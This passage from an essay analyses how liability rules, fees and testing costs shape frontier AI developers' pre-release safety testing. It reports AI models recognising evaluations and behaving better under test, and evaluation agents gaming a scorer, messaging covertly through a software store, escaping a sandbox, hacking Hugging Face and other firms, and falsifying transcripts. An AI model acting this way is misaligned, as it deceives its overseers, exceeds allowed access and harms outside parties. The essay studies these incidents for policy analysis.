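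Trout makes a similar criticism of the American indemnity program for nuclear power, which set fees according to a plant's maximum output. An operator could lower its fee by building a smaller plant but not by running it more carefully. An AI fee that depended mainly on computing power would likewise encourage developers to train smaller models, not to test them better. Charging the fee at release, based on the model's test results, would reward testing more directly. But officials would then have to judge the quality of the tests, as a private insurer would.

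The fees could also pay for safety research, and the government could add more money to projects that more developers support. If that research made tests cheaper, developers would release safer models, though they would still fall short by the same number of nats.

### Making rivals pay the excess

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that rival developers pay for catastrophic damages that the responsible developer could not afford. Each developer's share would depend on its estimated risk, based on measures such as its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, which share the cost when one of them fails.

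Much more money would be available. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are together worth more than $6 trillion. If they tested as carefully as a single firm of that value with a launch profit of $50 billion, the shortfall for a $10 trillion harm would be about 0.5 nats, compared with 2.3 nats for a firm worth $1 trillion. But the three companies would not act as a single firm, and an AI disaster would probably reduce the value of all of them at once.

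The plan might not increase what a developer can lose by releasing a model. In its simplest version, rivals pay only after that developer has run out of money. The developer can still lose only what it owns, so its launch threshold stays the same unless its rivals press it to test more.

Friedman expects them to do so, through agreements on safety practices, outside audits and mutual insurance. They would also have a reason to share safety tools. Rivals understand AI tests better than most insurers or officials, and a company that might owe a trillion dollars would not accept a superficial report. But it would also profit from delaying a competitor's good model, so it might demand too much testing. Developers also may not want to show each other their test results. The formula for each company's share doesn't reward testing either, since a developer could double its tests without changing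 its computing power or revenue.

The main objection is that a developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to help pay. Making it exhaust its own assets first largely avoids this problem, but Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could interrupt valuable safety work or let less careful companies buy its technology. If rivals paid before the developer's assets ran out, it would have less to lose and so less reason to test, unless it had to repay them later. Friedman also points out that none of this will matter much if courts rarely find developers liable.

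Shared funds could help victims even if they didn't lead developers to test more. Tran (2026) points out in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that research on responsible AI has focused much less on compensation than on prevention. But a fund that paid victims without charging more to the developers that took the greatest risks would not change the incentive to test.

### Charging more for smaller accidents

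In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil describes the extra penalty for smaller accidents as pulling forward the expected liability for uninsurable risks. In the example from the previous section, the penalty raises a developer's expected payment from about $10 billion to about $100 billion. If the developer's profit from the launch were $50 billion, it would have no reason to test without the penalty. With the penalty, it would test about as much as society would want, if society's benefit were also $50 billion.

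Trout doubts that this would work in practice. Courts might struggle to find accidents that are reliably related to disasters. Developers would also learn little from the penalties about which dangers to fix, so they might prefer to spend money on lawyers.

Chen and Hua (2024) reach a related result in *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, which models products such as self-driving cars. The company chooses how much autonomy to give the product and how much to invest in safety research. Besides ordinary accidents, the AI might cause a harm so large that holding the company fully liable is impractical. Chen and Hua find that making companies pay more than the actual harm for ordinary accidents can benefit society by discouraging them from giving products too much autonomy, even if it also reduces safety research. A well-designed rule can produce both the right level of autonomy and the right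 amount of research, provided that the research reduces AI's risks in general.

The result changes if companies can aim their research at the extreme risk alone. In the version published in *The Economic Journal* in 2026, Chen and Hua conclude that no liability rule can then be fully efficient, and that regulating the extreme risk can work better. They do not model testing before release, but much of it is targeted in this way. A test of whether an AI model can help someone make a biological weapon, for example, does little to prevent everyday mistakes.

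Suppose a product has a 20 percent chance of an ordinary accident costing 10 and a 1 percent chance of an extreme one costing 1,000, of which the developer can pay only 100. The expected harm is 12, but the developer expects to pay only 3. Raising damages for the ordinary accident from 10 to 55 would make the developer's expected payment equal the expected harm. The next table gives the value of a round of testing and repairs that halves one or both risks.

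| Risks halved | Value to society | Value to the developer, ordinary damages of 10 | Value to the developer, ordinary damages of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Ordinary accident only | 1 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Extreme accident only | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Higher damages give the developer exactly the right incentive to run tests that reduce both the risk of ordinary accidents and the extreme risk. But they give it far too much incentive to run tests that address only ordinary accidents, and no extra incentive to run tests that address only the extreme risk. A developer could therefore spend heavily on testing and do well on most of its tests, yet leave the extreme risk almost unexamined.

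Weil's penalty has the same weakness if a developer can prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. It works better if small accidents and disasters have the same cause, such as a model's tendency to ignore instructions, because tests for one would also reveal the danger of the other. Penalties hundreds of times larger than the damage would also give developers a strong reason to hide small accidents or settle claims quietly. If models needed approval before release, a regulator could act before any accident happened, but it would still have to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

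## What testing costs and what developers do now

The launch threshold depends on the price of evidence as well as on the penalty. When tests are cheap, a firm launches once its estimated probability that the model is dangerous falls to about *k*/(*l* − π), where *k* is the cost of getting one nat (a unit of information) from testing. A developer that pays twice as much per nat therefore accepts twice the risk. For an AI developer, the visible costs are staff and computing power, but delay probably costs more.

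### The price of a week

Developers rarely publish what they spend on testing a model, but an outside investigation gives some idea of the scale. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done. They used about $400,000 of computing credits, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

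A week's delay can cost far more. Suppose a launch is worth $50 billion, as in the earlier examples, and rivals will overtake the new model a year from now whatever its developer does. Each week of delay then costs the developer a week of sales, worth nearly $1 billion. A developer with no rivals could collect the same $50 billion a week later and lose only the interest, about $48 million at 5 percent a year.

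This difference matters a great deal if a nat of evidence takes a week to collect. Without rivals, the trillion-dollar developer that is certain to pay for harm launches when its posterior probability that the model is dangerous is about 0.005 percent. If a dangerous model would do $10 trillion of harm, the expected harm at launch is $0.5 billion. With rivals, the developer launches at about 0.1 percent, and the expected harm is about $10 billion.

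Society may lose much less from the delay than the developer does, because customers can use a rival's model in the meantime. Poggi and Strulovici treat the two costs as equal. If a week's delay costs society only the $48 million, the developer's shortfall grows by the logarithm of 20, or 3 nats, from 2.3 to 5.3. The formula slightly misstates the cost of delay, since a developer that later abandons its model loses no sales by waiting. This hardly changes the launch threshold, because a developer close to it is almost sure to launch.

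Developers can save time by running automated tests in parallel, but experts still need time to attack a model and interpret what it did. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that computing power keeps lowering the cost of producing work with AI, while human time limits how cheaply anyone can check it. METR had more than a thousand very long transcripts to read in its work at OpenAI, so it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that an AI checker may share blind spots with the system it checks.

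Developers can also save time by testing an unfinished version of the model while training continues. The results then come from a model that differs somewhat from the one the public will use.

Testing also takes staff and computers away from building the next model. Figueroa and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI team that worked on long-term risks. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of its computing power but did not deliver it, and later disbanded the team.

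### Noisy tests and models that recognize them

Noise raises the cost of evidence just as a higher running cost does. The cost of a nat is *k* = *c*σ²/2, so doubling either the running cost, *c*, or the variance of the noise, σ², doubles it. In the example with a profit of 1 and a cap of 10, this doubling raises the posterior at launch from 0.112 to 0.227 percent.

Noisier tests also take longer. With a prior of 10 percent, the firm expects to gain 4.8 nats of evidence before it stops testing. If the variance doubles, it stops after an expected 4.0 nats, but each nat takes twice as long to gain, so testing lasts about 70 percent longer on average. The firm then launches at twice the risk, but an outsider who judged by testing time would think it had become more careful.

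Test results are even noisier when a model can recognize that it is being tested. Suppose a dangerous model recognizes half of its tests and behaves in those exactly as a safe model would. If the developer can tell which tests the model recognized, it can discard them, and each nat of evidence costs twice as much. If the developer can't tell, the average gap between a dangerous model's score and a safe model's score halves. The evidence per test grows with the square of that gap, so each nat costs four times as much.

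| Change in testing | Cost of a nat | Posterior at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.112% |
| Running cost or noise variance doubles | 0.02 | 0.227% |
| Model recognizes half the tests, and the developer can't tell which | 0.04 | 0.459% |

A model's ability to recognize tests can also limit how much evidence they provide. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of recognizing every test of a certain kind. It would then be at least a tenth as likely as a safe model to produce any run of clean results, however long. Tests of that kind can therefore never provide more than 2.3 nats of evidence for safety, while the firm with a prior of 10 percent needs 4.6 nats to launch. If the firm allows for recognition, it must find a different kind of test or give up the launch. Otherwise it will launch believing that the risk is 0.112 percent when it is about 1.2 percent.

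Models could already tell tests from ordinary use fairly well in 2025. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to distinguish transcripts of the two. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have ranked them correctly about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 reports that the model remarked that it might be in a test in about 13 percent of transcripts from an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns associated with such remarks, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its good behavior depended partly on recognizing the test.

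Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident also tried to change the evidence. In their written reasoning, they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts to see how they had reached their answers. They looked for ways to edit, delete or fake those transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it checked. The noise in the economic model is random, but an AI that can alter its own record may bias the score toward safety, and collecting more of the same evidence doesn't correct that bias.

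### Testing time and outside access

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. The newspaper's sources said testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with the newer model o3. One person who tested GPT-4 said testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient. METR, which tested o3 before its release, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time and with only simple tools around the model.

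A developer may collect as much evidence in a shorter testing period if automation gathers in a day what once took a month. But automated tests are best at measuring dangers that someone has already thought of. If some dangers still take two months to find, a week of automated testing would miss them, no matter how many tests were run.

Outsiders often can't judge the safety evidence when a model is released. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the following month without a system card, saying the model was not at the frontier. OpenAI may have reasonably assumed that such a model was unlikely to be dangerous, but outsiders had little evidence to check that assumption.

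The terms of METR's visit to OpenAI show how much outside scrutiny depends on the developer's consent. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the researchers back twice after they raised questions about gaps in the data. They received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and unusually fast access to OpenAI's models to analyze them. METR took no payment apart from free credits.

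OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's published report except the general scope and terms of the visit, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. An evaluator that needs an invitation has reason to be tactful, even if the developer doesn't pay it. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that it made some drafting and redaction decisions partly out of concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

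A fuller investigation would also examine what in a model's training caused the misbehavior and whether the planned fixes would work. METR estimates that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. Holding back a release for that long would cost a developer far more than paying the investigators.

### Do signs of danger lead to more testing?

Poggi and Strulovici's result predicts that a developer will demand more evidence for a model it suspects is dangerous. Company safety frameworks contain similar rules. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI starts with automated tests that are cheap to repeat. Results above a preset warning level can lead to a "deep dive", which may include red-teaming and costly outside evaluations. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets alert thresholds below the ability levels the company considers dangerous, to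 leave time to respond.

Before Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, the policy used a different trigger for full evaluations. A model needed one if it was notably more capable than the last model to receive one, for example because its training had used four times as much effective computing power. Under that rule, the developer had reason to suspect a model because of its likely ability, before any test had gone badly.

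Some cases fit the prediction. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, and Google responded by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused work on an unreleased model after it escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and posted to the website GitHub.

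In other cases, developers took precautions against a suspected danger without determining whether it was real. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give dangerous help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It released the model with stricter safeguards and said that only more detailed study could determine the level of risk. A developer can often add safeguards sooner than it can finish such a study, so its framework may lead it to add safeguards instead of studying the risk further. That can also be better for society, provided that the developer tests the safeguards.

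Developers can also restrict who uses a model. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public in April 2026, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and gave it to selected organizations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

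A restricted release, which the economic model leaves out, gives the developer some income while it continues to learn about the AI system, and fewer people can misuse the system. This lowers the cost of delaying a full launch, so the developer can wait for more evidence, as long as the first users are trustworthy and the system can't do great harm in their hands.

A dispute in early 2026 shows that it isn't always clear what a developer must do after a warning. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required. The model had reached the "High" level for cybersecurity, and the group said this required specific protections against a model that deceives people or hides its abilities. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI rejected this reading but called the framework's wording ambiguous.

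The events before the Hugging Face break-in are the clearest evidence against the prediction. OpenAI later reported that in May, agents had used its software store in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents using an improvised message board to move through OpenAI's network. The staff on call decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July, agents compromised the software store and caused an outage. The attack on Hugging Face began about a week later.

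These warnings should have raised OpenAI's estimate of the danger. The theory treats a firm as a single decision-maker that acts on everything it knows, but in practice the person who sees a warning may not be the one who decides how much to investigate or whether a project can wait. So some employees could have strong evidence of danger without the developer testing any harder.

Even many such cases would be weak evidence about the effect of liability. More capable models give developers more reason to suspect danger, but they also bring larger profits, more public attention and closer government scrutiny, any of which could lead to more testing. Testing can also raise suspicion, because a developer that tests more thoroughly finds more to worry about. And outsiders learn about developers' suspicions mainly from the documents of companies that tested and chose to publish.

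A better comparison would use models from the same developer that scored just above and just below an alert threshold. Their dangers and profits should be similar, so a jump in testing at the threshold would probably be due to the framework. So far there are too few models to make this comparison convincing, and it would show only that the developer follows its own rules. To learn whether liability matters, researchers would need a change in what some developers can lose, like those Boomhower studied among Texas drillers and Akey and Appel studied among chemical plants.

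### What competition does

A firm with rivals loses more by delaying, but its rivals may also investigate harms themselves. Figueroa and colleagues compare a single firm with two firms that compete for a whole market. If both competitors develop a working product, the one with the better combination of development effort and luck wins the market.

They prove that each competing firm investigates less than a monopolist would, because time spent investigating harms makes it more likely to lose the market. The firms' combined investigation can still exceed the monopolist's, since either firm may discover the harm. In their numerical example, a monopolist would devote 47.5 percent of its resources to investigation, which gives it a 47.5 percent chance of finding out how harmful the product is.

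| Importance of luck in winning the market | Share of resources each rival spends on investigation | Chance that at least one rival learns the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 18% | 33% |
| 1.75 | 29% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 31% | 52% |

When luck matters little, neither firm investigates. When it matters a lot, a firm loses less by diverting resources, and the two firms together learn slightly more than the monopolist would.

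The rivals' higher total is less reassuring for AI. In the example, either firm's discovery becomes public and applies to the winner's product, which makes sense for a chemical that both firms would sell. But a test of one company's AI model may reveal little about another's, and the company may not publish the result. The developer that wins the market would then have only its own evidence, which in the example is less than a monopolist would collect. The firms also investigate to avoid a ban by a cautious regulator, so the example doesn't measure how liability would affect them.

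Competition can affect a company's safety rules as well as its budget. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to meet conditions, including publicly acknowledging the change, but a careless rival could still lead it to lower its standards.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a more favorable result for some firms. It studies one company that provides an AI model and several competing businesses that build the model into their products. In one example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice. Each such accident costs the agency money, and both the agency and the provider can pay for extra safety training to make accidents rarer.

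Competition generally leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. A safer chatbot lowers an agency's costs and helps it take business from the others, but the industry as a whole gains nothing when business moves between agencies. Competition also reduces each agency's profits, though, so stronger competition doesn't always increase total spending on safety.

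The provider may spend too little on safety because it must bargain over its fees and keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety measure would cost the provider 6 and save its customers 10. If the provider can recover only half of that saving, it gets back 5 and rejects the measure. The customers would collectively be better off paying for it, but they negotiate separately, and the resulting fees don't cover the cost. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard would raise investment, although a very strict one could drive the provider out of the market.

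The two papers disagree mainly because they consider different harms. In Tsoy's model, the business that uses the AI pays for accidents the AI causes, so safety makes the product more profitable. In Figueroa and colleagues' model, investigation makes it harder to win the market. Competition should therefore encourage developers to test for faults that annoy or embarrass their customers, but it is more likely to discourage tests for dangers to outsiders. Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risks, and it covers spending on safety training, not on gathering evidence about whether to launch.

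### Tests that do harm themselves

The Hugging Face incident showed that a product can do harm before its release, though economic models of testing usually assume it can't. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. The agents used several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent model that OpenAI had not released.

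OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. Some agents had tasks that were impossible because of benchmark errors, and they began to look for ways to cheat. They found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the store from which they all downloaded software. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents assigned work to others, and hundreds looked for a general way to fool the scorer.

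About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that their main aim was to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw to reach Hugging Face's servers. They also entered other companies' systems, including those of a Modal Labs customer.

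Similar accidents happened in other tests. Anthropic's models had also entered other organizations' systems during evaluations. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during tests run by two outside partners. SHOOTonline carried a report in August that a Meta model had hacked another company while a contractor, Irregular, was testing the model. Meta blamed a configuration error.

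California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. According to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the complaint accuses the company of knowingly developing and testing its technology without adequate safeguards and monitoring. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also claims that OpenAI misled the public and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights or safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards.

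Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is an offense only if someone does it knowingly, and OpenAI may not have intended to attack Hugging Face. A public nuisance claim avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require showing that the company chose its victim.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from those he considers dangerous. The changes could matter more than the money, because a firm has no reason to avoid a decision if the penalty is no larger than the profit from it.

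### Safer tests or fewer tests

A developer that is liable for test accidents can save money by containing its tests better or by running fewer of them.

The accidents so far have been small enough for a large developer to pay for. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for remedies that included $100 million of computing power, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That sum is about 0.01 percent of OpenAI's value in March 2026, but 250 times the $400,000 of credits that METR used. If an evaluation the size of METR's had a 1 in 250 chance of causing a $100 million accident, the expected damages would equal its computing budget.

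A developer could therefore face full liability for accidents during tests while a cap still limits its liability for a catastrophe after release. The example with a profit of 1, a cap of 10 and a harm of 1,000 shows why this combination is awkward. Suppose the firm has a prior of 10 percent, and collecting a nat of evidence costs it 0.01 and does 0.02 of expected harm to outsiders. Suppose also that containment costing 0.005 would reduce this harm to 0.002.

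| Liability for test accidents | None | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm contain its tests? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Firm's cost per nat | 0.010 | 0.017 | 0.015 |
| Posterior at launch | 0.112% | 0.192% | 0.169% |
| Expected harm from tests, per product developed | 0.096 | 0.008 | 0.009 |
| Expected harm after launch, per product developed | 1.01 | 1.73 | 1.52 |

Strict liability and negligence each prevent about nine tenths of the harm from tests. But both make testing cost the firm more, so the firm stops testing sooner, and the extra harm after launch is several times larger than the harm prevented. Negligence does less damage than strict liability because a firm that contains its tests properly owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

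This doesn't justify letting developers run dangerous tests freely. In the example, negligence would benefit society if test accidents did more than about six times as much harm. The low cap on liability after release also contributes to the damage. Raising that cap from 10 to 14.5 would offset the higher cost of testing under negligence, and the firm would launch at nearly the same posterior as before.

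Henry and colleagues' case for lenient liability applies to pre-release evaluation, which has large benefits for people whom a dangerous model might otherwise harm. Poor containment adds nothing to those benefits, unless tighter containment makes the test less realistic. A court order or safety standard on containment could therefore make tests safer without making developers pay for each accident that good precautions fail to prevent, though it would still raise the cost of testing somewhat.

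California's suit could lead developers to test more safely or to avoid some tests. If the court faults OpenAI for weak isolation and for ignoring alarms, other developers can avoid the same ruling by fixing those problems. If developers conclude that testing a dangerous model is itself a legal risk, they may avoid the tests most likely to reveal what it can do. Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* does not clearly separate testing from deployment. It criticizes both and describes the model as one that OpenAI had released, although the agents were under evaluation.

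Outside testers may be the first to withdraw from testing. A small contractor could not pay the damages from a break-in at a large company, and it doesn't share in the profit from the model's launch. It might refuse to test hacking ability, or ask the developer to promise to cover any damages. Such a promise would keep the contractor in business but give it less reason to check its own configuration. The developer would then have to supervise the containment itself, which takes more staff and time and makes the test less independent.

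## Lower penalties for developers that tested more

An evidence-based penalty, which economists call a tariff, depends on the test evidence a developer had at release. Unlike a flat penalty, it can be lower for a developer that tested more. The developer pays only if harm occurs, so a court never has to assess the tests behind a product that caused no harm.

### Why a court need not ask what the firm believed

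Two firms with identical test results may have started with very different priors. A regulator might want to ask each firm for its prior before testing begins, and offer a menu of penalty schedules designed so that each firm does best by choosing the one meant for its prior. Such a menu would be hard to run because firms would have to commit to a schedule before deciding how much to test or knowing whether they wanted to launch anything.

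Poggi and Strulovici prove in their Theorem 1 that the regulator can apply one schedule to every firm and still produce any launch thresholds that a menu can.

The proof turns a menu that works into a single schedule. Each firm launches at one particular level of evidence, so the penalties its schedule sets at other levels never apply to it. The regulator can raise those penalties to the maximum without affecting honest firms, and doing so makes lying about the prior less attractive. Two firms that launch on the same evidence must already face the same penalty, because otherwise the one with the higher penalty would have claimed the other's prior. Each level of evidence at which some firm launches therefore has exactly one penalty, and the regulator can combine these into one schedule that sets the maximum penalty at every other level.

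A court applying the schedule after an accident has to establish how much evidence the firm had, but not what it privately believed. In the lead paint case, the court would have had to examine the research Sherwin-Williams did before selling its paint. Whoever writes the schedule still needs to know a lot in advance, including firms' profits, the cost of testing and the range of likely priors.

### A penalty that falls in steps

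Under the schedule in that proof, a firm that collected more evidence than it needed can face the maximum penalty, which no legislature would want. Proposition 3 shows that this can be avoided with a penalty that never rises as the evidence of safety grows. Such a penalty can produce the launch thresholds the regulator wants if there are finitely many possible priors and the thresholds meet two conditions. They must be at least as strict as those firms would choose under the flat maximum, and they must require more evidence from firms with higher priors.

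The numerical example shows how to design a penalty that falls as a firm tests more. It assumes a profit of 1, a cap of 10, a harm of 1,000 and a cost of 0.01 per nat of evidence. Under a flat penalty of 10, a firm with a prior of 1 percent launches after collecting 2.2 nats, and a firm with a prior of 10 percent launches after collecting 4.6. Suppose the regulator wants each firm to collect half a nat more.

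| Evidence at launch | Penalty if harm occurs |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.7 nats | 10 |
| 2.7 to 5.1 nats | 8.4 |
| 5.1 nats or more | 5.6 |

At a penalty of 8.4, the firm with the 1 percent prior is just willing to continue from 2.2 to 2.7 nats. But the lower penalty also applies to the firm with the 10 percent prior, which would now stop at 4.4 nats instead of 4.6. The penalty at the last step has to be low enough that this firm continues from 4.4 to 5.1. The more confident firm won't test that much, because it would have to spend another 0.024 on tests to avoid only part of an expected penalty of 0.006. By Lemma 1, for any set of priors, a step just low enough to make a suspicious firm continue never makes a more confident one continue.

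Both firms now launch at a posterior of 0.068 percent instead of 0.112 percent. The firm that was more worried at the start pays a lower penalty if harm occurs, because it tested more.

### How much a waiver can buy

Proposition 3 sets no limit on how strict the thresholds can be, because Poggi and Strulovici allow negative penalties, which are payments to the firm. A court can normally do no more than forgive the whole penalty. If the regulator knows the firm's prior, the schedule needs only one step. For that case, the next table gives the highest penalty at which the firm would still collect the extra evidence.

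| Extra evidence required (nats) | Posterior at launch | Highest penalty that persuades the firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.068% | 8.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.041% | 1.1 |
| 1.04 | 0.040% | 0 |
| 2.0 | 0.015% | The firm receives 65 |
| 4.7 | 0.001% | The firm receives about 3,700 |

Waiving the penalty entirely makes the firm gather 1.0 of the 4.7 missing nats. When the firm is ready to launch, at a posterior of 0.112 percent, it expects to pay a penalty of 0.011. A waiver can't save it more than that, which is about the cost of one more nat (0.01).

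Collecting the full 4.7 nats would cost the firm about 0.047 times its profit, so even if the penalty were waived completely, the firm would need to be paid about 0.037 times its profit to be willing to do it. If the firm receives this money only when harm occurs, which happens about once in 100,000 launches at society's threshold, the payment has to be about 3,700 times its profit, or nearly four times the harm. The payment would cost the government little on average, but it would go to a company that had just caused a catastrophe.

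The same calculation works for other firms. Let *a* be the posterior at which the firm launches under the flat maximum, and let *r* be the factor by which the regulator wants to reduce it. With cheap tests, the highest penalty ψ that persuades the firm satisfies

ψ*a*/*r* = *la* − π(*a* − *a*/*r*) − *k* ln *r*

The left side is the penalty the firm expects to pay if it collects the extra evidence. On the right are the penalty it would otherwise expect, the profit it loses on products that the extra tests lead it to abandon, and the cost of those tests. Since *a* is about *k*/(*l* − π), this simplifies to

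ψ = π + (*l* − π) *r* (1 − ln *r*)

The cost of a nat no longer appears in the formula. If the cap is many times the profit, ψ reaches zero just after ln *r* passes 1, so a full waiver yields about one nat whether a nat costs $10 million or $1 billion.

For the $10 trillion harm discussed earlier, the trillion-dollar developer that is certain to pay falls 2.3 nats short of society's standard. Waiving its penalty if it met that standard would still leave it 1.3 nats short. The $4 trillion company falls only 0.9 nats short, and reducing its penalty from $4 trillion to about $0.8 trillion if it met the standard would close the gap. Lower penalties can close the gap for a firm able to pay for more than about a third of the harm, but they make little difference for the smaller firms.

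### Rewards and fees that do not depend on harm

A regulator that could pay a reward at launch would need far less money, because the firm would be sure to receive it. In the example, a reward of 3.7 percent of the firm's profit for reaching society's threshold would close the gap. But officials would have to check the tests behind every release, not just the rare ones that caused harm.

Charges and rewards that apply whether or not harm occurs can also lead firms to test dangerous products less than safe ones, as in Poggi and Strulovici's example of a launch fee. To see why, suppose two firms can run the single test from earlier, which costs 0.05 and gives a clean result for 90 percent of safe products and 30 percent of dangerous ones. One firm knows its product is safe, and the other knows its product is dangerous. Each owes a launch fee of 0.5, which a clean result reduces to 0.4.

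The test saves the safe product's maker 0.09 on average, so that firm tests. It saves the dangerous product's maker only 0.03, so that firm pays the full fee and launches without testing. If the discount instead applied to a penalty for harm, only the dangerous product's maker would test, for any discount above 0.17, because the safe product's maker would never owe the penalty.

For a firm in between, with a posterior of *p*, a fee discount of *d* is worth *d*(0.9 − 0.6*p*), which falls as suspicion rises, while a penalty discount of *d* is worth 0.3*dp*, which rises with suspicion.

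A fee discount above 0.17 would prevent the reversal in the single-test example, because both firms would test. Keeping the penalty for harm alongside a reward also helps. In the numerical example, if the penalty of 10 stayed in place, a reward for collecting 6.9 nats would lead the firms with priors of 1 and 10 percent to collect 6.9 nats each.

### Reasonable care as a one-step penalty

Negligence is already an evidence-based penalty with a single step, because meeting the standard of due care reduces the damages owed to zero. The limit on waivers therefore applies to negligence too. How the firm in the example responds depends on the posterior that the court's standard implies:

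| Posterior required by the standard | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Above 0.112% | Stops testing as soon as it meets the standard, earlier than it would under strict liability |
| From 0.112% down to 0.040% | Meets the standard |
| Below 0.040% | Ignores the standard and launches at 0.112% |

American courts often judge care by what an industry usually does, but a company can follow common practice and still be found negligent. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Few tugboats carried one, but the court found a breach of duty because a radio cost little compared with the lost cargo.

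By the same reasoning, the firm in the example would be at fault. When it stops at 0.112 percent, another nat would cost 0.01 and reduce expected harm by about 0.7. A court that applied this reasoning fully would set the standard at society's threshold, 0.001 percent, and the firm would ignore it. The product would be safer if the court required only 0.040 percent, because the firm would comply.

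Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can also define reasonable care, particularly the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. In a supplement on generative AI, NIST suggests that developers have a plan to halt development of a system that poses unacceptable risks. Many leading developers don't appear to have one, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that these developers may already be in breach of their duty. They seem optimistic that a court would agree, because NIST tells users to apply the framework as best suits their own needs and, as they acknowledge, the framework offers no clear template for the most advanced AI. NIST also mainly asks for procedures and documents, which a developer could produce without collecting any particular amount of evidence.

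### Protection in return for certification

Some proposals would have experts judge developers before an accident instead of leaving it to courts afterward. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that governments license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Developers that chose to join would be immune from tort claims over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. They would still be liable for their own accidents, such as a model escaping from a test and defrauding people.

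Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't pay when a caller commits fraud, and notes that such industries are heavily regulated instead. He also argues that judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and that only about half the money awarded in tort cases reaches the victims.

The scheme is voluntary, so it can't require much additional testing. A developer will join only if that testing costs less than the liability it escapes. For the firm in the example, that liability is about the price of one nat. Lower legal bills or a better reputation could persuade it to accept more testing. But Ball wants several certifiers to compete for developers, and a certifier that demanded too much would lose them. Under his proposal, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's license, which would remove the protection from all its clients. This gives developers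 a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but it would also punish careful developers for another client's accident, so officials might be slow to revoke a license.

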